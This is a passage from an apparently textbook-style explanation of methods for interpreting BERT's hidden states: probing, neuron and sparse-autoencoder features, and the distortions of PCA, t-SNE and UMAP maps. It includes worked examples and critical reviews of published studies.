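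*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) removes a property from BERT's hidden states and measures how the model's predictions change. The method trains a linear classifier for the property, then subtracts the part of each hidden state that the classifier used. If the classifier depends on the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and the hidden state is (3, 2), their dot product is 3.4. Subtracting 3.4 × w leaves (0.96, −0.72), whose dot product with w is zero. A new classifier may still find the property along another direction, so the method repeats these steps until a linear classifier is no more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

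BERT had to identify the word at each position from that position's final hidden state, with no words masked. The intact model was right 94% of the time. Removing a large part of any vector does damage, so the comparison is with removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, property removed |
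|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Removing part-of-speech information worsened word prediction by 28 points more than removing random directions did. The probe for named entities was the most accurate, yet removing that property worsened prediction by only 9 points. The probe's accuracy is less impressive given that most words are not names, so always guessing "no entity" would already score 86%. The probe for phrase starts beat guessing by 26 points, but removing that information did not make word prediction worse. Neither a probe's accuracy nor its lead over guessing would have predicted which property mattered for word prediction.

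The removal takes out only what a linear classifier can use, so BERT might still use the property in a nonlinear form. It may also take out other information that lies along the same directions. Removing random directions does not control for this, because they are unlikely to line up with anything in particular. The result for phrase starts applies only to predicting words from the last layer, and the information could still help earlier layers or a different task.

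### Predicting what words mean

Some researchers probe for knowledge about the world, such as the fact that ravens are birds. They use feature norms, which are lists of properties that people name when asked about a word. The McRae norms cover 541 concrete nouns and 2,526 features. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) uses these norms, among others, to turn BERT's vectors into readable features. Good predictions suggest that the vectors contain the knowledge, but may not prove it.

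In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with BERT's initial vectors, then corrupted the features in various ways. For each held-out noun, they used the F1 score to compare the ten features with the highest predicted values against the real list. Since a noun has 13.4 features on average, a score of 0.25 means that about three of the ten features are correct.

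| Features to predict | Score from BERT's vectors | Score from the features themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Real, but with random categories | 0.23 | – |
| Shuffled, same number per noun | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| A random number in every cell | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column gives a ceiling, which is the method's score when the input was the list of features itself. That score was only 0.27, mainly because 67% of the features each belong to only one noun, so the method cannot learn from the training data to predict them for a new noun. BERT's 0.25 therefore looks poor in absolute terms but is close to the best possible here. Without the ceiling, we could learn little about BERT by comparing this score with one from another set of norms.

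Shuffled features scored 0.10, which is 40% of the 0.25 for real features, or about one correct feature in ten instead of two or three. On a larger set of norms, the scores were 0.06 for shuffled features and 0.18 for real ones. These gaps are too large to support the statement by Abdelhalim and colleagues, in a 2026 summary of these results, that shuffled features "reached nearly the same scores" as real ones. The 0.10 is fairly close to the shuffled features' own ceiling of 0.13, but that is a different comparison. Still, 0.10 is well above zero for features that have nothing to do with the nouns. One possible cause is that some features stayed common after shuffling, so a method could score by guessing them for every noun. A baseline that does only this would show how much of the 0.10 it explains.

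"Nearly the same" better describes the result of the test with random categories, where the score fell from 0.25 to 0.23. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced only the categories. A raven, for example, might lose "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" and become a fruit, a building and a musical instrument. All its other features stayed in place, so most of the score could still come from them. The small drop shows that the overall score is a poor test of whether BERT's vectors reflect categories, though they may still reflect them. Scoring the category features separately would be a more direct test.

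Their most damaging result comes from the Binder norms, in which people rated how strongly words relate to 62 dimensions such as brightness or taste. The rank correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.74. Herasimchyk and colleagues then replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the dimension, so that "raven" and "bright" would get 1. The correlation was still 0.71 in their table (0.73 in their text). These new ratings ignore what the words mean, but they follow a pattern, since all five-letter words have exactly the same ones. A method can therefore do well by learning a ranking that many words share, without learning anything about what each word means.

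A different measure does distinguish meaningful data from meaningless data. Herasimchyk and colleagues checked how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the norms were also its neighbours in the predictions. On the Binder norms, the share was 56% for real ratings, 30% for the length differences and 19% for shuffled ratings. On the McRae norms, it was 37% for real features and 19% for shuffled ones. They conclude that BERT's vectors preserve which words are similar, but that the method cannot establish which features make them similar. "Raven" may lie near "crow" because both are birds, both are black or both occur in similar sentences. All these tests use the vectors from before the first attention step, so they don't show how well the hidden states of later layers would do.

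## What does a single neuron or learned feature stand for?

A probe can find only properties that someone has labelled. To look for others, researchers often start with a single entry of the hidden state, which most of the work in this section calls a neuron. They run thousands of sentences through BERT, rank them by the value of that entry, and read the top ten. If they share a topic or a structure, the neuron may be detecting it.

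The same method works for any direction in the space of hidden states. A sentence's activation is then the dot product of its hidden state and the direction. For example, if the hidden state is (0.5, 2, −1), the second neuron has an activation of 2, and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has an activation of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. A concept direction is one along which a concept becomes steadily more common.

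### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated a neuron, using [CLS] vectors from the last layer of BERT-base without fine-tuning. The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash, which on its own would suggest that the neuron detects song titles. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a sample from online novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

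To find out how common this is, two annotators judged each of 87 sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences picked at random. To count, a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
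|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.80 |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.89 |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.05 |

The low figure for random sentences shows that the annotators were not imagining most of the patterns. But neurons did no better than random directions, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is poor evidence that BERT uses that neuron for a concept.

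The patterns also changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. The 25 sets in the first row are spread over these corpora, so the average may come from far fewer than 25 neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' use of the [CLS] vector is open to question, because Devlin and colleagues warned that it means little before fine-tuning. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that these vectors still form coherent clusters of sentences. A fine-tuned classifier could behave differently.

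### Why the patterns change

One cause is that each corpus covers a narrow range of English. Sentences from the four corpora fall in largely separate regions of BERT's space, and a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its [CLS] vector. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, the top sentences from one corpus all had higher activations than those from the other.

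This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues think the patterns arise mainly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along a direction are then often neighbours, so they resemble one another whatever the direction stands for. To test this, they compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions, which can be at most 1, was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but neither overlap looks large, so the test supports their explanation less strongly than they suggest.

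A few unusual sentences also recur across neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left these questions out. Some patterns probably came from the annotators, since one reported 40 patterns in 25 sets and another 23 patterns in 40 sets.

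Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- **Global:** moving in one direction leads to more sentences about mathematics from any starting point.
- **Dataset-level:** the direction works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- **Local:** sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

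They looked for global directions by counting words. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into five groups by activation, then checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 2/5! = 1.7% of neuron-token pairs. In single corpora, it happened for 23% to 30%. The frequency rose in all four corpora for 0.8% of pairs and fell in all four for another 0.8%, while practically none would do either by chance.

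BERT therefore has some global directions, but most of the steady trends in one corpus do not hold in all the others. The top ten sentences are a poor guide to both global directions and corpus-specific trends, because each sentence involves several concepts and a trend across the whole range may not be obvious at its extreme end.

### From neurons to learned features

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for why single neurons have mixed meanings. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than its hidden state has entries by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. Each entry then contributes to many directions. If this is right, researchers should look for the directions instead of reading the entries one by one.

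In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) found the individual entries of BERT's hidden states meaningless, so they learned a dictionary of directions, called factors, for all 12 layers together. Each hidden state is approximately a sum of a few factors with positive weights. In the initial vectors, the top examples for factor 30 used "left" in several senses. By layer 4, the top examples all used it as a verb meaning "departed".

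They then checked this reading on sentences with human-labelled parts of speech. A classifier that used only the activation of factor 30 in layer 4 identified "left" as a verb with an F1 score of 96.5%. A BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. The comparison favours the classifier, which had to handle only one word, but its score does show that the reading holds beyond the top examples.

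A sparse autoencoder learns a similar dictionary with a small neural network. Its first half turns a hidden state x into a long list of feature activations z, and its second half uses them to add up learned directions into a reconstruction x̂. A common version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (1.2, 1.6). The first two directions reconstruct it exactly with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third direction alone also does so with an activation of 2, so its sparsity penalty is smaller. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the K largest activations.

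Ideally, each feature would be active when one concept is present and inactive when it is absent. The training objective does not require this, because it rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whatever those features mean.

### Sparse autoencoders on BERT and ModernBERT

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder on the hidden states of a BERT-base model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science/technology. The autoencoder represents each token's 768-number hidden state with 8 active features out of 6,144. Their tool, SAEfarer, shows each feature's top examples next to the classifier's predictions. Some features responded to sports statistics, Nintendo consoles or hostages.

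To help users choose which of the thousands of features to inspect, SAEfarer can rank them by how often the classifier makes a particular error when they are active, such as labelling a science article as business. A high-ranking feature may point to a type of article that the model tends to misclassify. But the ranking counts a feature as active however weak its activation, and weak activations often have a different meaning from strong ones. One feature's strongest activations concerned nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concerned international conflict in general. Another responded strongly to the Space Shuttle and weakly to "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space.

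Five PhD students who tried the tool generally liked it, but some doubted the quality of the features. A student who copied a highlighted passage into the tool's test box could get different activations, because the original values also depended on the rest of the article. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show correlation, not causation. For example, a feature for sports statistics will be active mostly in sports articles, whether or not the classifier uses it. The examples also come from a single news corpus, so the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found could occur here too.

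Mamalakis and colleagues used a TopK autoencoder on the last layer of their ModernBERT classifier for Alzheimer's disease. They expected word scores to be more stable when calculated from features with clearer meanings. For the network they had trained to combine six scoring methods, their measure of instability fell from 5.05 to 1.62 for patients and from 5.07 to 1.00 for healthy controls. For gradient times activation, a standard method, it hardly changed (from 5.61 to 5.63 for patients). The autoencoder therefore mainly helped methods that weren't gradient-based, and it most helped a network already trained to be stable.

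They also gave the highlighted tokens to ChatGPT, which found more clinically meaningful indicators in the explanations that used the autoencoder. This tests how plausible the explanations seem to a language model instead of a clinician. Neither result shows what any individual feature stands for.

### Features in random networks

The main objections to sparse autoencoders come from experiments on decoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia decoders with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A language model then described each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, and used the description to recognise where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those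 from the trained ones.

A random network has learned nothing about language, but its input still has structure. If the same word always starts with the same vector, a feature can respond to that word in any layer. The features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average score as proof that autoencoders find something real in trained models, though they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real there.

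The random networks scored lower at smaller model sizes. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, is close in size to the smaller models, so these scores might distinguish a trained BERT from a random one more clearly than they do in larger models. Training an autoencoder on a random BERT would test this with little compute.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They first created artificial hidden states, each with 100 entries, from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. TopK, the type used in both the BERT and ModernBERT studies, recovered the most, at 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding most of the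 directions that produced it.

They then trained autoencoders on the decoders Gemma and Llama. In some, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values, and in others they could move only a limited distance from a random start. These are results for Gemma, with the first row from a different type of autoencoder than the other two:

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near a random start | Fixed at random |
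|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Score for editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random versions match the trained ones holds mainly for the middle column. The directions in that column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a component of 0.6 at right angles to its start, which leaves considerable room for learning. Fully random directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, but they matched trained ones when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single feature (both scored 0.70 in one setting), perhaps because, among 73,728 features, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

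### Simpler methods and better tests

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that the benefit of autoencoders often depends on what they are compared with. In work on decoders, classifiers that use autoencoder features have beaten ones that use the last token's hidden state, but the apparent advantage shrank when the ordinary classifiers could also combine all the tokens. In a test of making Llama answer in a chosen language, shifting the hidden state directly scored 84.5, while shifting it through autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

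Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when researchers can already name and label the property they want to study. An autoencoder is more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label based only on selected top-activating examples as weak evidence, and a description that predicts activation on new texts, both with and without the concept, as moderate evidence. Showing that the model uses the feature also requires an intervention.

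The obvious intervention is to change a feature's activation and replace the hidden state with the new reconstruction. But this also removes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and that loss alone can change the prediction. A better edit adds only the difference to the original hidden state h:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where D holds the feature directions, and z and z′ are the activations before and after the change. To switch off a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2, researchers would subtract (1.2, 1.6) and leave the rest of the hidden state alone. Even this can mislead, because an edit may change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. On the BERT news classifier, a first test would be to switch off the feature for sports statistics and see whether the probability of "sports" falls further than after an equally large change in a random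 direction.

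## What does a two-dimensional map keep and lose?

A two-dimensional map draws each hidden state as one point in a scatter plot. A reader can look at thousands of vectors at once, whereas a probe or a learned feature usually isolates one property at a time. But reducing each vector from 768 numbers to two inevitably loses information. For example, at most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, while 769 can in BERT's space. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) cite their own theoretical work indicating that any method limited to a few dimensions misrepresents which points are neighbours in almost all datasets.

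Different mapping methods lose different information. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted citations of 78 such methods in 21,249 papers from outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. The three most cited were t-SNE, PCA and UMAP, which are also used to make most maps of BERT.

### PCA keeps the largest differences

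Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average hidden state from every hidden state. It then finds the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most, and a second direction, perpendicular to the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Each resulting vector's dot products with these two directions are its coordinates on the map.

An invented example has four hidden states with three entries each: (4, 2, 1), (4, −2, −1), (−4, 2, −1) and (−4, −2, 1). Each entry averages zero, the entries are uncorrelated, and their variances are 16, 4 and 1. The two directions of greatest variance are therefore the first and second entries, and the map keeps (16 + 4)/21 = 95% of the variance. In real data, each direction is usually a mixture of all 768 entries.

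A PCA map projects the data onto a plane, so it can shrink distances but never stretch them (unless the plotting program rescales an axis). Two points are therefore at least as far apart in the full space as they are on the map. Closeness on the map is much weaker evidence of closeness in the full space. For example, a new hidden state of (4, 2, −1) would land on top of (4, 2, 1), although the two vectors differ.

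Two-dimensional maps of text data often lose far more than 5% of the variance. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of mapping methods, maps 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each turned by a language model into a vector of 768 numbers. The first two PCA directions held only 6.6% of the variance, and the map was a blur with little useful structure.

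### t-SNE keeps neighbours together

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, from 2008) is designed to put points near their closest neighbours, at the expense of most other distances. It starts by converting the distances from each point i into shares that add up to 1, called affinities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖²/2σ_i²)

This is the softmax function again, applied to negative squared distances. The number σ_i determines how fast a neighbour's share falls with distance. For a point with only three neighbours:

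| Squared distance of the neighbour | Share if σ = 1 | Share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Users set the perplexity, and the program searches for the σ that gives each point that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the shares. It acts as an effective number of neighbours, so three equal shares give a perplexity of 3. The program then combines the two directions of every pair into one affinity, P_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, where n is the number of points.

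Next, the program calculates affinities between the points on the map, here with positions y:

Q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

This curve falls more slowly than the one for the original space. At a distance of 3, its numerator is 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the first formula with σ = 1. Moderately close points can therefore be further apart on the map, which helps because a plane has too little room for all the neighbours a point can have in 768 dimensions.

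Finally, the program moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch

Σ P_ij log(P_ij/Q_ij)

A pair of neighbours that the map has pulled apart, with P = 0.10 and Q = 0.01, adds 0.23 to this sum. A pair with the two values swapped contributes −0.02, so the main penalty is for separating neighbours. The Q values must add up to 1, so any affinity given to pairs that are not neighbours leaves less for other pairs. This keeps the map from collapsing into one heap.

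These formulas explain why readers often misread the distances between clusters and the sizes of clusters. With σ = 1, the numerator in the first formula is about 10⁻²² for a squared distance of 100 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ for a squared distance of 400. Both are practically zero, so the objective contains almost no information about which of two remote clusters is nearer. Cluster sizes are unreliable because σ adapts to each point. If all the distances within one remote cluster are twice as large as those within another, doubling σ for its points produces the same affinities, and the two clusters can appear equally tight.

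### UMAP pulls harder

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection, from 2018) links every point to a chosen number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour before calculating the weights. With a scale of 1, neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and neighbours at 11, 12 and 13 get the same weights. UMAP then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes other points apart until the layout settles.

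UMAP works much like t-SNE, which also in effect pulls neighbours together and pushes everything else apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main difference is that UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes clusters more compact. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP showed larger groups with clearer gaps, while t-SNE brought out subtopics, such as single countries within the group about countries. UMAP's neighbour count plays the same role as t-SNE's perplexity, with higher values favouring broader structure over small local groups.

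| | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps best | Directions of large variation | Nearest neighbours |
| Main setting | None | Perplexity, or number of neighbours |
| Distance between two clusters | At most the true distance | Not readable |
| Size of a cluster | Its spread in two directions only | Not readable |
| Axes | Fixed directions in the full space | No meaning |
| A new text | Two dot products | No ready formula in the standard versions |

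A clustering program assigned the colours on the Wikipedia maps from the UMAP map itself, and a language model then named the groups. The colours are therefore not independent confirmation of the clusters, although they look like it. De Bodt and colleagues disclose how the groups were made and warn against using them for further analysis.

### The same map from much weaker clusters

To measure how strong a clustering is, Bergam and colleagues mostly use the silhouette score. For one point it is

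s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of the point's own cluster and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The average over all points runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 meaning that the clusters are barely separate.

Suppose a dataset has two clusters, and the squared distance between any two points is 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters. Suppose we then add 100 to every squared distance.

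| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

In the second dataset, all points are almost equally far from one another, but t-SNE produces the same map. Adding a constant C to the squared distances multiplies the numerator and denominator of the affinity formula by exp(−C/2σ²), and the factor cancels. Each affinity is therefore unchanged at any given σ, so the same perplexity setting gives the same σ. AttentionViz relies on this property of softmax to shift all of BERT's keys without changing any attention weight.

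Bergam and colleagues prove that any dataset with a positive silhouette score has impostors of this kind, with scores as close to zero as one likes and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE results. They built one for a standard dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was very hard to tell from the original's. They also showed that nearly identical datasets can produce strikingly different maps, by taking 200 points that were all the same distance from one another and altering those distances very slightly in several ways.

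An exact impostor dataset needs nearly as many dimensions as it has points, so one made of 768-entry hidden states can have at most 769 points. Approximate impostors arise more easily. For example, independent random noise with a variance of 0.065 in each of 768 entries adds about 2 × 768 × 0.065 = 100 to every squared distance. Many analysts run PCA before t-SNE to remove such noise, which breaks the exact equality. But in a test with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

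Whether this is a fault depends on the question. The clusters in the second dataset are real, since every point is still closer to all members of its own cluster than to any member of the other, and a classifier could separate the two perfectly. If the extra 100 is noise, ignoring it is helpful, as Bergam and colleagues concede. But the map doesn't show how large the difference between the groups is, so two separate clusters of film reviews can't support the conclusion that BERT represents praise and criticism as sharply different things.

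### Outliers and one inserted point

The same cancellation hides outliers. If a point's squared distances to its neighbours are 1,001, 1,004 and 1,009, its shares are the same as those for 1, 4 and 9 in the table above. A point's shares add up to 1 however remote it is, so t-SNE has to place it near something.

Bergam and colleagues measure a point's remoteness as the gap between it and all the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points. They prove that for large datasets this number cannot exceed about 3.3 on any finished t-SNE map, whatever the data look like, and in their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the other records. UMAP also hid outliers, but it tended to put them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE more often left them at the edge.

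Adding a point in the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE map more than adding one far away. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map hardly changed.

This happens because of high-dimensional geometry. On average, the squared distance between two points in a dataset is about twice the squared distance from a point to the centre. In 2,000 dimensions nearly all pairs are close to that average, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most others and receives a large part of their affinity. No flat map can show this correctly, because a point in a plane can be the sole nearest neighbour of at most five others. A lower perplexity makes the problem worse, since each point then spreads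 its affinity over fewer neighbours. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shape of its clusters.

They repeated the test on text, using RoBERTa vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points built to connect the topics could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE map, while adding 1,100 distant outliers did not weaken the clusters. The connecting points were artificial averages of existing vectors, so the experiment shows that t-SNE is fragile, but not that ordinary collections of articles contain texts with this effect.

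### What the maps are good for

The case for t-SNE rests partly on proofs. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019), whose results Bergam and colleagues summarise, showed that t-SNE displays clusters as separate groups if they are compact and far enough apart in the full space. However, clusters on the map do not establish that the data has strong clusters. Nor does a map without clusters rule them out, because some real datasets have clear clusters that do not meet the conditions of the proofs, and t-SNE can fail to show them.

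A second argument for maps is that nothing else reveals unexpected features of the data so quickly. De Bodt and colleagues, who include one of UMAP's inventors, compare maps to microscopes. Some of them had mapped article abstracts and unexpectedly found groups of retracted papers. Maps can also expose duplicated samples and wrong labels. A distorted map is good enough for such uses because the analyst goes back to the original data.

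In tests of six methods on four datasets from text, cell biology and genetics, t-SNE preserved neighbours best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to reproduce all distances, preserved overall layout best. For 3,450 human genomes, t-SNE and UMAP showed populations as separate clusters, whereas PCA showed gradual transitions between several of them. A child with parents from different continents can end up inside one cluster instead of between two, which makes the populations look more separate than they are. On a map of sentiment, a review that is half praise and half complaint could similarly end up inside the positive or negative cluster.

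They mainly advise using maps to find hypotheses and testing those hypotheses separately, normally in the full space. They advise against running clustering, classification or regression on the two map coordinates. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, likewise tell users to confirm by experiment whatever a UMAP map suggests.

The natural way to test whether two groups of hidden states are separate is to train a probe on the full vectors and evaluate it on new texts. This measures only whether the groups can be told apart, while the silhouette score also depends on how far apart they are relative to their spread. In the example with the added 100, a probe would separate the groups perfectly in both datasets, even though the silhouette score would fall from 0.67 to 0.04.

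### How researchers misread them

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers and draws on interviews with users of such methods and specialists in them. It reports that practitioners frequently use t-SNE and UMAP to study relations between clusters, although the maps often distort the distances between clusters. It attributes this misuse mainly to users' limited knowledge of the methods. Earlier warnings, mostly in academic papers, had little effect.

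Cashman and colleagues found similar problems when they read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common use of a map was to compare several clusters, which 46 of the papers did. Some papers interpreted the distance between clusters on maps that do not preserve it, or treated the four quarters of the plot as four groups. Others ran statistical tests on the reduced coordinates. Many did not report optional settings such as perplexity, so a reader cannot tell whether the map shown was the only one made or the most convenient of many. Cashman and colleagues call these errors common but don't count them, so their study gives little evidence of how often each occurs.

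They also object to using PCA to look for clusters because it can misrepresent them, and a group that looks tight on the map may not be a cluster in the full space. Any gap on a PCA map is real, but points on the same side of it can still lie far apart along the directions the map leaves out.

### Checks for a map

The **shared nearest neighbours** score measures how well the map preserves local structure. It is the share of each point's 10 nearest neighbours in the full space that are also among its 10 nearest on the map, averaged over all points. With 1,000 points, a random layout would score about 1%, so a score of 30% is much better than chance even though most neighbours on the map are wrong.

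**Correlation of distances** measures how closely the distances between all pairs of points on the map correlate with those in the full space. It tests the overall layout. A high value can still come mostly from a few remote groups, even when the arrangement inside each group is quite wrong.

De Bodt and colleagues used both measures and point out that absolute values are hard to judge because nobody knows the best possible score for a given dataset. Neither measure reliably detects exaggerated clusters. Adding a constant to all squared distances leaves their order unchanged, so the neighbour score and any rank correlation stay the same. Comparing the silhouette score on the map with the one in the full space can reveal the exaggeration.

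**Repeated seeds and settings.** t-SNE and UMAP can produce different layouts from different starting positions, so a pattern that appears with only one seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) or one perplexity deserves little trust. Many current programs calculate the starting positions from the data, so a new seed may change very little. In that case, varying the starting positions as well and leaving out a random tenth of the texts each time is more informative. A stable pattern can still mislead. The two clusters with a silhouette score of 0.04, for example, could appear in every run.

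When a coloured map seems to show a relation between position and label, shuffling the labels measures how much of it chance could produce. Suppose a map shows 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and on average 62% of a review's ten nearest neighbours in the full space share its label. Shuffling the labels 1,000 times and recalculating the figure each time will give results centred on about 50%. If none of them reaches 62%, chance is a poor explanation for the original figure.

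Hidden states from the same review resemble one another, so shuffling the labels on a map of tokens should leave all the tokens of a review with the same label. De Bodt and colleagues note that supervised mapping methods use the labels to pull the classes apart. Such a method may produce separate groups even from meaningless labels, so the analyst has to shuffle the labels first and rerun the whole procedure, rather than just shuffle the colours on the finished map.

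## What have maps of BERT's hidden states shown?

The best-known map of BERT shows how it represents one word across many sentences. For *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) built a program that finds 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word, runs them through BERT-base, and uses UMAP to plot the word's hidden state from each sentence as a point. For "die", the points form well-separated clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, a point's position also roughly reflects how many people died.

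### Testing the clusters in the full space

UMAP can make weak clusters look strong, so Coenen and colleagues used the full vectors to test whether a word's sense could be predicted from its position. Their training examples came from SemCor, a collection of texts labelled with word senses. They averaged the hidden states for each sense of a word, then assigned each new occurrence of the word to the sense with the nearest average. If a word was missing from the training texts, they chose its most common sense.

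This method had an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense and 70.1 for a similar test of ELMo. Accuracy rose from layer to layer. BERT's hidden states therefore reflect word senses, but the gain of 6.3 points over choosing the most common sense is modest given how neat the clusters on the map are. One reason may be that "die" has very different meanings, whereas SemCor also separates close ones, such as the senses of "went" in "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach".

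Coenen and colleagues also trained a matrix to bring uses of a word with the same sense closer together. It reached 71.2% accuracy with only 128 numbers per word, which they take as a sign that word sense occupies a small part of the space, perhaps separate from grammar. But a random matrix of the same size reached 69.6%, so most of this accuracy does not depend on learning particular directions.

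### Adding a sentence with the opposite sense

If context determines a word's position, a misleading context should move it. To test this, Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses, and joined each pair with "and". They then divided the cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and the central point of its own sense by the similarity between that hidden state and the central point of the other sense. A ratio above 1 means the word is closer to its own sense.

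In the last layer, joining the sentences lowered the average ratio from 1.43 to 1.28 and raised the share of words closer to the wrong sense from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding a random sentence instead did not change the ratios.

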